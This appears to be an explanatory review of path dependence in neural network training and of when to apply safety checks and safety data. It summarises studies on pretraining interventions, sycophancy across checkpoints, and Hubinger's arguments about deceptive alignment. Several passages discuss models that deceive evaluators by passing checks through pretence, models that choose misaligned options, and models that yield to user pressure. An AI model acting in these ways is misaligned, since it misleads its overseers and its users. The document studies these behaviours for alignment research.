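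Turner later specified that the argument about reward covers only model-free policy gradients, in which an agent learns what to do without using a model of the world to search for rewarding plans. Critics pointed out that some systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, do search this way. Such a system can find a good move that it has never tried, so its early rewards have less influence on what it does later.

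Evidence from humans is only suggestive. Turner noted that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward system, which supports the claim that reinforcement creates other values first. But ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, found that the theory resembles conditioning, a well-studied form of learning, and omits top-down influences in the brain that could make values less tied to particular contexts. Genes may also shape values in ways that shard theory doesn't yet describe, in which case adults could share a value largely because they share genes, not because of their early rewards.

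## When in training to intervene

If shard theory is right about the diamond robot, its developers should take the most care over the first rewards it receives. That care is wasted if later training replaces whatever those rewards produce. Anyone who trains a model must similarly decide when in the run to use tests, corrections and safety data, because all of them take resources.

### What each view recommends

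On the high path-dependence view, developers should inspect and correct a model early in training. Some checks, such as working out the model's goals, may only be possible while it is fairly simple. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only until the model passes a certain level of intelligence. If early properties persist, developers can confirm honesty before that point and expect it to last.

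The drawback is that a laboratory that reimplements another's safe training method with slightly different settings might get an unsafe model. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that laboratories might have to copy each other's procedures very closely. They also think small differences in training probably affect alignment more than capabilities. If so, the second laboratory's model would perform well and give no obvious sign of a problem, whereas the laboratory would notice if the model's capabilities had suffered too.

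On the low path-dependence view, early checks stop being reliable because late training may reorganise the network, so developers should concentrate on the data, the training objective and the final stages. The advantage is that one laboratory's results should carry over to others that train in similar ways. Developers might even be able to choose an inductive bias, for example by penalising networks with many connections, and rely on training to follow it. On the high path-dependence view, this is almost impossible because there may be no route to the solution that the penalty favours.

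In Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams, a late feature E can destroy the earlier features C and D. Suppose C makes a model corrigible and D makes it deceptive. If E forms in a model with C, the model loses its corrigibility near the end of training, even though that property looked stable at every earlier check. E would also remove the deception from a model with D.

Developers who don't know which view is right therefore face a tradeoff. A late check is more likely to be valid, but the model is then at its most capable and so most able to pass by pretending. An early check is harder to fool, but its result may no longer apply by the end of training.

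### What a timing experiment has to separate

Suppose developers add documents about honest AI systems early in pretraining, and the finished model deceives users in 15% of test cases instead of 30%. The documents may have changed the model in a lasting way, or they may have made it easier to correct during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Or the model may just have seen more of these documents than if the developers had started later.

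Testing the models before post-training helps to show whether the documents made a lasting change or only made the model easier to correct. If the rates at that point were 20% with the documents and 40% without, the documents had already changed the model's behaviour. If both rates were 40%, the difference emerged only during post-training. The experimenters could then extend post-training. If the model without the documents eventually caught up, the documents would have reduced the post-training needed without changing the final result.

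To rule out the effect of quantity, an experiment must add the same number of documents at different times. Most experiments instead vary when they start adding documents and continue to the end of pretraining, so starting earlier also means adding more documents.

### Feedback and safety data during pretraining

In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens, using an automatic scorer in place of human judgement. In their most successful method, a marker before each sentence or line told the model whether the scorer had rated it good or bad. The model still learned from bad text, but developers could ask for good text by starting the prompt with the "good" marker.

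The team compared models that had these markers throughout training with models that had them only for the last half or the last tenth. In one test, models with markers throughout generated about 1.3 pieces of personal information, such as names and email addresses, per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for models with markers for the last half and 2.3 for those with markers for the last tenth. Having markers from the start also helped against an adversary that kept searching for prompts likely to draw out personal information. After ten rounds of this search, the model with markers throughout did as badly as a model with late markers did after one.

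The models that started receiving feedback earlier also received two or ten times as much of it, so these results don't show that early feedback is better than late feedback. Korbak and colleagues linked alignment to the quantity of feedback. They also fine-tuned models on ordinary language tasks but measured only the models' performance on those tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reduction in unwanted text survives later training.

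Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing more directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the risks and conversations in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. Some models also trained on harmful text with a warning marker inserted. They introduced the safety data at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, the models trained only on safe text.

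In ordinary text generation, models were safest when safety data was delayed until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. This held both straight after pretraining and after post-training that included examples of refusals. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, so removing harmful text was not enough. Timing still mattered after the team fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety. After this fine-tuning, starting safety data at about 20% gave the best results.

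Another method of generating text keeps several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning marker. With this method, models that had seen the safety data from the beginning were usually the safest, perhaps because they had the most practice at linking the marker to harmful text. But starting at 20% or 60% worked better against an attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests.

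A developer who chose a starting point by inspecting the models' internal activity would have picked yet another one, 0%, because a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had started there. But those models weren't the safest in ordinary generation.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn sturdier safety behaviour if it understands language first. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation or fully separate timing from dose. Models that started on the mixture containing safety data 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training saw 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of it. The team argue that timing must matter in its own right because more safety data didn't always make a model safer. That result shows that more isn't always better, but the same pattern would appear if a moderate dose were best regardless of when the model received it.

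### Text about aligned and misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems changes how it behaves when it takes the role of one. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of "midtraining" on more selective data. They also trained some of the models on synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The team added these documents throughout both stages, during midtraining only, or in an extra billion tokens at the end.

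Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one question, the model designed its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions about situations that the synthetic documents covered. In both columns, the prompts told the model that it was an AI.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Tokens added | Before post-training | After post-training |
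|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned AI | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned AI | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

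Documents about aligned AI had a large effect that survived post-training. Before post-training, adding them late had the stronger effect, even though the dose was 11 times smaller. Post-training then removed more of that late effect. The model trained on aligned documents throughout kept about 80% of its advantage over the baseline, compared with 54% for midtraining only and 61% for the extra stage. Early learning may last better, or the larger dose may explain the difference. The practical difference for a developer was small, since adding the documents at the very end gave a final rate only two points higher than adding them throughout.

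The documents about misaligned AI had a more surprising effect. Before post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option slightly more often than the baseline. After post-training, it chose that option much less often than the baseline. The contrast was clearer on a separate set of textbook questions for which the team had written no documents. Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned option on 39.6% of these questions and the other model on 40.1%. After identical post-training, the rates were 38.8% and 19.1%. Comparing the models' rates before post-training would not have predicted this gap.

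This looks like an early change that made later correction easier. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, citing earlier work in which exposure to undesirable text made the corresponding behaviour easier to target in post-training. But they used a fixed amount of post-training, so it isn't clear whether the baseline would have caught up with more. The result could also be a fluke of one run. The same model had unexpectedly become more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about misaligned AI, and they could not explain why.

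Two pairs of models in the table received the same dose of documents at different times, either in midtraining or in the extra stage. With misaligned documents, their final rates differed by less than a point. With aligned documents, the extra stage did better by about six points, but the uncertainty from varying the wording of the questions was about half that difference. Timing was also not the only difference, because the synthetic documents made up half of the extra stage and only about 1% of midtraining. Both stages come late in training, so the comparison can't show what the same dose would do near the start of pretraining.

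The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds. Their post-training also focused on refusing harmful requests and included little about deception or seeking power, which the questions tested. Post-training aimed at those problems might remove more of the original difference. The benefit of aligned documents persisted through further training unrelated to safety, but it didn't prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

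*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) isolates the effect of quantity by adding the documents in a single stage, after pretraining, and varying their amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in three base models. Every model then goes through the same two stages of fine-tuning. An experiment on timing would instead place the same documents, in the same concentration, near the beginning, middle or end of pretraining. Repeating it with several seeds and several lengths of post-training would test all three explanations, but it would be expensive, because a full run of a model like those of Tice and colleagues takes about 20,000 GPU hours.

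### Whether checkpoints predict the finished model

A developer who inspects a model early in training also needs to know whether the results will still hold at the end. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to please the user. They examined 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining.

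In each test, the model received a short story and a verdict on it that the researchers had written as if it were the model's own. In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts, and the verdict might be that this was wrong. The user then disagreed, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers could measure the effect of the pressure itself by comparing the model's answers after disagreement with its answers after a neutral remark. They used 240 stories and repeated each with the opposite initial verdict.

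Models' average level of yielding was usually in place before post-training. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, disagreement made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Two thousand steps later, after data containing instructions had been added to the training mix, the increase was 59 points. Another model yielded strongly from its first available checkpoint, and a third yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Between the end of pretraining and the released model, the average typically rose or fell by about 11 points.

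The particular stories on which a model yielded were much less stable. To measure this, Huang and Cai predicted how strongly pressure would affect the released model on each story. One prediction used only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. A second prediction also used its responses to pressure. They then calculated

I = 1 − (error of the second prediction) / (error of the first)

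An I of 0 means the earlier responses to pressure added nothing, and an I of 1 means they removed all the remaining error. At the end of pretraining, the median I across 29 models was 0.03. Supervised fine-tuning checkpoints reached 0.39 to 0.89 in two model families. Checkpoints from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, usually reached 0.78 or more. The pattern of vulnerability therefore formed mostly in post-training and had largely settled after preference optimisation.

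Pretraining still had some influence on the pattern. In some cases, a pretraining checkpoint's answers without pressure explained 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's responses under pressure, and the checkpoint's internal activity sometimes added information. When developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to OLMo-3 7B, the pretrained model predicted the result much better, with I between 0.33 and 0.94. How long an early check stays valid therefore depends on what training comes next.

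Models that shared a pretrained base but had different post-training changed their verdicts under disagreement on different stories. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. Of the stories identified using Tülu-3 70B's preference-optimisation checkpoint, 90% were among the fifth on which the released model was most vulnerable. The figure was 50% for stories identified using a related model, and random choice would give 20%.

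Huang and Cai's results are good evidence of low consistency over time between pretraining and post-training, at least for this pattern. They don't show whether similar training runs would give similar results, because the related models had different post-training data and objectives, and the study didn't repeat any run with another seed. They also don't show whether early history has a lasting effect. Testing that would require giving identical post-training to models with different histories, and Tice and colleagues have released models that would suit this test.

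### Choices that make sense on both views

Developers can check a model at several stages without first deciding which view is right. The most useful times to check are probably just before and after a change in the data or objective, since yielding by OLMo-3 more than doubled within 2,000 steps of one such change. Developers should use the same questions each time and compare individual answers as well as averages.

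Under both views, it is worth correcting a model that fails an early check. The correction prevents a lasting problem if early properties persist, and if they don't, it was unnecessary but probably used few resources. A passed check is less reliable, because a late component like E could still remove the property. Developers therefore need to test the finished model again, and repeat the test after any further fine-tuning, even on a subject as harmless as mathematics.

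For the same reason, it makes sense to include some safety data during pretraining and more near the end. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents lowered the models' average performance on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points, and Sam and colleagues found no obvious downside to starting early. A developer who already has a pretrained model doesn't need to start again, because a late addition captured most of the benefit in Tice and colleagues' tests.

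Developers who save frequent checkpoints can return to a point before a problem appeared and continue training differently. They can also use checkpoints from several small runs of their own process to measure how early in training a test starts to predict the finished model's behavior. That helps them decide how to divide their effort between early correction and the final stages. A larger model might behave differently, so they would still need to repeat the tests on it.

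One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* pointed out that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers can treat it as a choice. For instance, training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network made its training runs more alike. A developer could look for similar changes that keep the results of early checks on a large model valid for longer.

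## Objections to the high-versus-low framing

Hebbar and Hubinger wrote at the end of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that it would be good to find out "which world we're in", one of high or low path dependence. Readers of that post and of Hubinger's talk raised several objections. They mostly accepted that training history can matter, but doubted that a single scale from high to low describes anything definite.

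### A property of a training process

Kirk questioned whether any one answer could hold for most of machine learning. He thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others aren't. If so, developers can choose how much path dependence they want. Hubinger agreed and called path dependence "an important intervention point".

The post had already said that the answer would vary by task and network design, so the objection is partly to its wording. The term "worlds" also fits poorly with the post's guess about a general factor, because researchers could detect such a factor only if training processes differ.

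Kirk also pointed out that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high. Two runs that clearly behave differently are enough to show that the training path can matter. Showing that it doesn't matter requires evidence that the finished models are equivalent on practically all inputs, and because their weights almost never match, "equivalent" has to be defined fairly abstractly. He doubted that anyone had conclusive evidence of this for any existing process. Even if two models agree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, they could still disagree on up to about 0.03% of similar inputs (at 95% confidence), and the test doesn't measure agreement on unfamiliar ones. Clear examples of high path dependence will therefore be easier to find than clear examples of low, whichever is more common. But a developer who cares about one property needs evidence only about that property, which is a more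 reasonable standard than equivalence on everything.

A description of a training process has to include its optimizer. One commenter complained that people discuss plain SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler, although large systems use AdamW, whose weight decay seems to be a strong part of their inductive bias. The stage of training matters too. A commenter on *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* sorts earlier experiments into those on fine-tuning and those on pretraining. The experiment with 100 copies of BERT belongs in the fine-tuning group, so it can't show how much separate pretraining runs would differ.

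### Natural variation and deliberate nudges

Another commenter on the post wanted a betting market on these questions and would have bet heavily on "basically no path dependence" for most current network designs, arguing that machine learning results replicate. Someone else offered to take the other side, citing the small network that was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and whose dividing line stayed different for at least 5,000 steps afterward.

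This network had two layers of 500 ReLU neurons each. The commenter used an L1 penalty, λΣ|wᵢ|, which pushes every weight towards zero with the same force whatever its size. Keeping the penalty on throughout training also changed the dividing line.

The commenter didn't explain why the change lasted, but the gradients may explain it. A neuron with input weight w and output weight a contributes a·max(0, wx) to the output. The gradient for a is proportional to max(0, wx), and the gradient for w is proportional to a. If the penalty drives both weights close to zero, both gradients stay close to zero after the penalty is removed. Once the remaining neurons fit the data, little error also remains to push the other neurons' weights away from zero.

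The commenter considered this the setting most favourable to path independence because the data were simple, the network was wide and the gradients were exact. The theory of linear models suggests otherwise, because a nearly linear network trained without noise or weight decay has nothing to erase the effect of a discarded phase. The demonstration is good evidence that the effect of a short early change can last, but weaker evidence that it would last in a large run with noisy batches and weight decay.

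Early changes to the penalty can have lasting effects in more realistic networks too. In experiments on image networks, using weight decay for only the first quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout, while starting it after that had little effect. A likely explanation is that weights usually grow early in training, and limiting that growth keeps later steps large relative to the weights. However, a quarter of a training run is a much bigger intervention than 100 steps.

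The second commenter also rejected the argument from replication. If 99.9999999999999% of random starting points led to the same kind of solution, replications would agree every time anyone checked, and finding a different solution by chance would take about 10¹⁵ runs. Picking out something that rare takes log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50, bits of selection, as much as fixing the results of 50 coin tosses. The commenter argued that a simple intervention can easily supply those 50 bits, since it changes the course of training rather than relying on chance.

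The linear model with two weights makes this plausible, because training on the input (1,1) with answer 1 never changes the difference between the weights. If the weights start at random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the chance that w₁ starts at least 1 above w₂ is about one in 1.3 trillion. But a few earlier training steps on the temporary example (1,0) with answer 1 would produce a difference of about 1 in nearly every run.

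The first commenter agreed about what a deliberate push can do, but used "path dependence" only for differences among the runs a training process normally produces.

To separate the two meanings, let P(z, u) be some property of the finished model, where z stands for the random choices in a run and u for a deliberate change, with u = 0 if there is none:

- natural variation = standard deviation of P(z, 0) across z
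- effect of a nudge = average of P(z, u) − average of P(z, 0)

In the linear example, let P be the model's output on (0,1). P naturally varies by about 0.07 around an average of 0.5, while the temporary example lowers that average by 0.5. Natural variation can also be large while the effect of an example is small, as with Speck and Shepard's single row of text, which mattered far less than the seed.

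A developer who wants to know whether an unwanted goal could arise by bad luck should measure natural variation. One who plans an early correction, or worries that somebody might tamper with the early data, should measure the effect of nudges. But the boundary between natural variation and nudges depends on which runs count as the same process. If another laboratory briefly uses an L1 penalty without meaning to steer anything, it makes the same change as the commenter, but someone comparing the two laboratories would see natural variation.

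### Loss, features and behaviour

Another commenter suggested that path dependence is low for loss but moderate to high for "specific representations and behaviours", and cited the 100 copies of BERT. This would explain why the person proposing the bet saw replication as such strong evidence. Replications usually compare scores, and training acts directly on the loss. It affects circuits and off-distribution behaviours only through their connection to the loss.

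Distinguishing representations from behaviour is useful, but both categories are too broad. Representations can agree in one respect and differ in another, as the title of Manning-Coe and colleagues' *Same features, different encodings* indicates. Looking further inside a network therefore doesn't always reveal more variation. Some behaviours also vary more than others. Every copy of BERT failed on passives, while scores on swapped sentences varied widely.

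In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, suggested testing models from different seeds on particular skills, such as matching brackets, completing acronyms or reciting memorised phrases. If one model has a skill halfway through training and another lacks it, researchers can check whether the difference is still there at the end. The answer might well vary from skill to skill, and a separate answer for each would be more useful to a developer than one average.

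### Consistency over time and between runs

The high-versus-low framing combines two separate ideas, whether early structure survives training and whether different runs reach the same result. A footnote in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* associates high path dependence with continuity between a model's early and final structure, and low path dependence with both the destruction of early structure and a stable final result that many routes lead to. Neither category fits a process in which early structures survive and the same ones form in every run.

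When a listener at Hubinger's talk asked about further possibilities, he conceded that a developer might be able to predict a finished model both from its own early stages and from similar runs.

Because the term "path dependence" covers two different things, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from an abrupt change during training. Nanda wrote that if the loss on a particular word stayed flat and then fell abruptly, this would suggest higher path dependence to him. Hebbar and Hubinger, however, listed abrupt transitions like grokking among the possible causes of low path dependence, because they can wipe out early circuits. Nanda also counted induction heads, which form abruptly, as evidence against path dependence because they appear at about the same point in many models. All three judgements can be reasonable, since an abrupt change may depend on an earlier structure, destroy one,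 or happen at the same time in every run. Researchers have to look more closely to tell which.

Even if the two kinds of consistency don't trade off, agreement between runs limits how much an inspection can add. Suppose that some share of CoinRun agents learn to run right, the rest learn to go for the coin, and every agent keeps the rule it has halfway through training. A halfway inspection would then predict the final rule perfectly, but so might a guess based on earlier runs:

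| Share of agents that run right | Accuracy of guessing the commoner rule | Gain from inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Early properties last equally well in every row, so an experimenter who measures only the gain from inspection could mistake high consistency between runs for low consistency over time. Inspection would still be useful in the last row to a developer with no earlier runs to go by.

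### Stages and end points

One reader of *How likely is deceptive alignment?* asked why analyzing the stages of training should be less useful if path dependence is low. If Hubinger is right about how early proxies turn into long-term goals, it isn't obvious why that account should fail just because runs converge. Another reader answered that, under low path dependence, the path gradient descent takes tells us little about where it will end up. Even if those stages produced a deceptive model, further training might still turn it into a corrigibly aligned one. The outcome would depend on things like how much of the space of possible models each type occupies.

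That answer works against an account that stops too early, but Hubinger's account continues to a supposed equilibrium in which the model's goal has stopped changing. If this is correct, convergence only means that other runs end in the same state. If training can still reach a corrigible model, the account is wrong about its last step. The disagreement is over what changes a network after its loss has stopped falling, and calling path dependence high or low doesn't resolve it. A stage-by-stage analysis and a formula for the end point can also both be right, as in a linear model, where following every update gives the same final weights as the formula.

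The stages of training also matter because a model might become able to do catastrophic damage while it still has a temporary goal that further training would have removed.

Another commenter on the talk wasn't sure that the path analysis's assumptions give path dependence at all. As the commenter understood it, the analysis assumes that every step reduces loss on the whole training set and that training never moves a model between states with equal loss. The order of the examples then can't matter, because every step follows the same overall slope. The assumptions do allow one form of path dependence, because two runs with different starting weights could still stop at different states with the same loss. In practice, order can matter too, since each batch gives a slightly different slope.

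The commenter then replaced the assumption about equal losses with the assumption that training always ends in one preferred state among those with the lowest loss. All runs would then agree, which sounds like the low path-dependence view. But on the commenter's reading, that view also requires training to balance loss against inductive bias, and here the bias only selects among states with equally low loss.

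Trading simplicity off against training loss can select a different model than using simplicity only to break ties in loss. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training pictures have the wrong label. A simple model takes 100 bits to describe and disagrees with those 20 labels. A longer model takes 600 bits because it lists the exceptions, and it fits every label. If each mistake counts as much as 10 extra bits, the simple model totals 300 bits and the longer one 600, so the trade-off selects the simple model. Tie-breaking selects the longer model because it has the lower loss.

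A good way of breaking ties can produce good generalisation, so the commenter went too far in concluding that a model which merely minimised its training loss wouldn't generalise at all. For example, a linear model that starts from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is sometimes the right answer. But the comment does show that Hubinger's second analysis needs training runs to agree with each other and also to favour solutions that are simple in his sense. The difference between balancing and tie-breaking matters less when he compares his three types of model, since he assumes that all three do perfectly in training. It would matter if a much simpler model with slightly higher loss were also available.

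### Where the framing helps

These objections seriously weaken the high-versus-low division as a general description of machine learning, but it is still a good way to find out what an argument assumes. For example, a developer might plan to confirm halfway through training that a model is honest, then publish the training recipe so that other laboratories can get the same result. This plan assumes that a model found to be honest at the halfway point will stay honest to the end of the run, and that similar runs will turn out alike. Both may be true, but the developer would need separate evidence for each.

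Hubinger's talk shows the same benefit. He argued once from the steps of training and once from simplicity, so critics could see which premise they were attacking. Wheaton disputed the order in which a model acquires its properties, while Kirk's objection about shared world knowledge concerned the length of finished models. If Hubinger had mixed the two arguments into one, a reply to either half could have been mistaken for a reply to the whole argument.

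The proposed bet shows how little the labels settle without further detail. Nobody could have decided who had won, because neither side had said what would count as path dependence. A usable version has to name the training process, the perturbation, the property and the time horizon. For the network in the demonstration, "basically no path dependence" could become the following claim, with a threshold chosen for illustration:

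| Part of the claim | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Process | A two-layer ReLU network, 500 neurons wide, trains on one fixed toy dataset with exact gradients and no penalty |
| Perturbation | The experimenter changes only the random starting weights |
| Property | The network's labels change on fewer than 1% of points in a fixed grid |
| Time horizon | The experimenter compares the networks after 5,000 steps |

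Changing the perturbation to 100 steps with an L1 penalty, followed by 5,000 without it, would create a different bet, which the second commenter could win even if the first won the original. They would also have to agree on the number of seeds. If 300 random starts produced no exception, exceptions could still occur in up to about 1% of runs, so no practical number of seeds would rule out the one-in-10¹⁵ outcome in the second commenter's argument.
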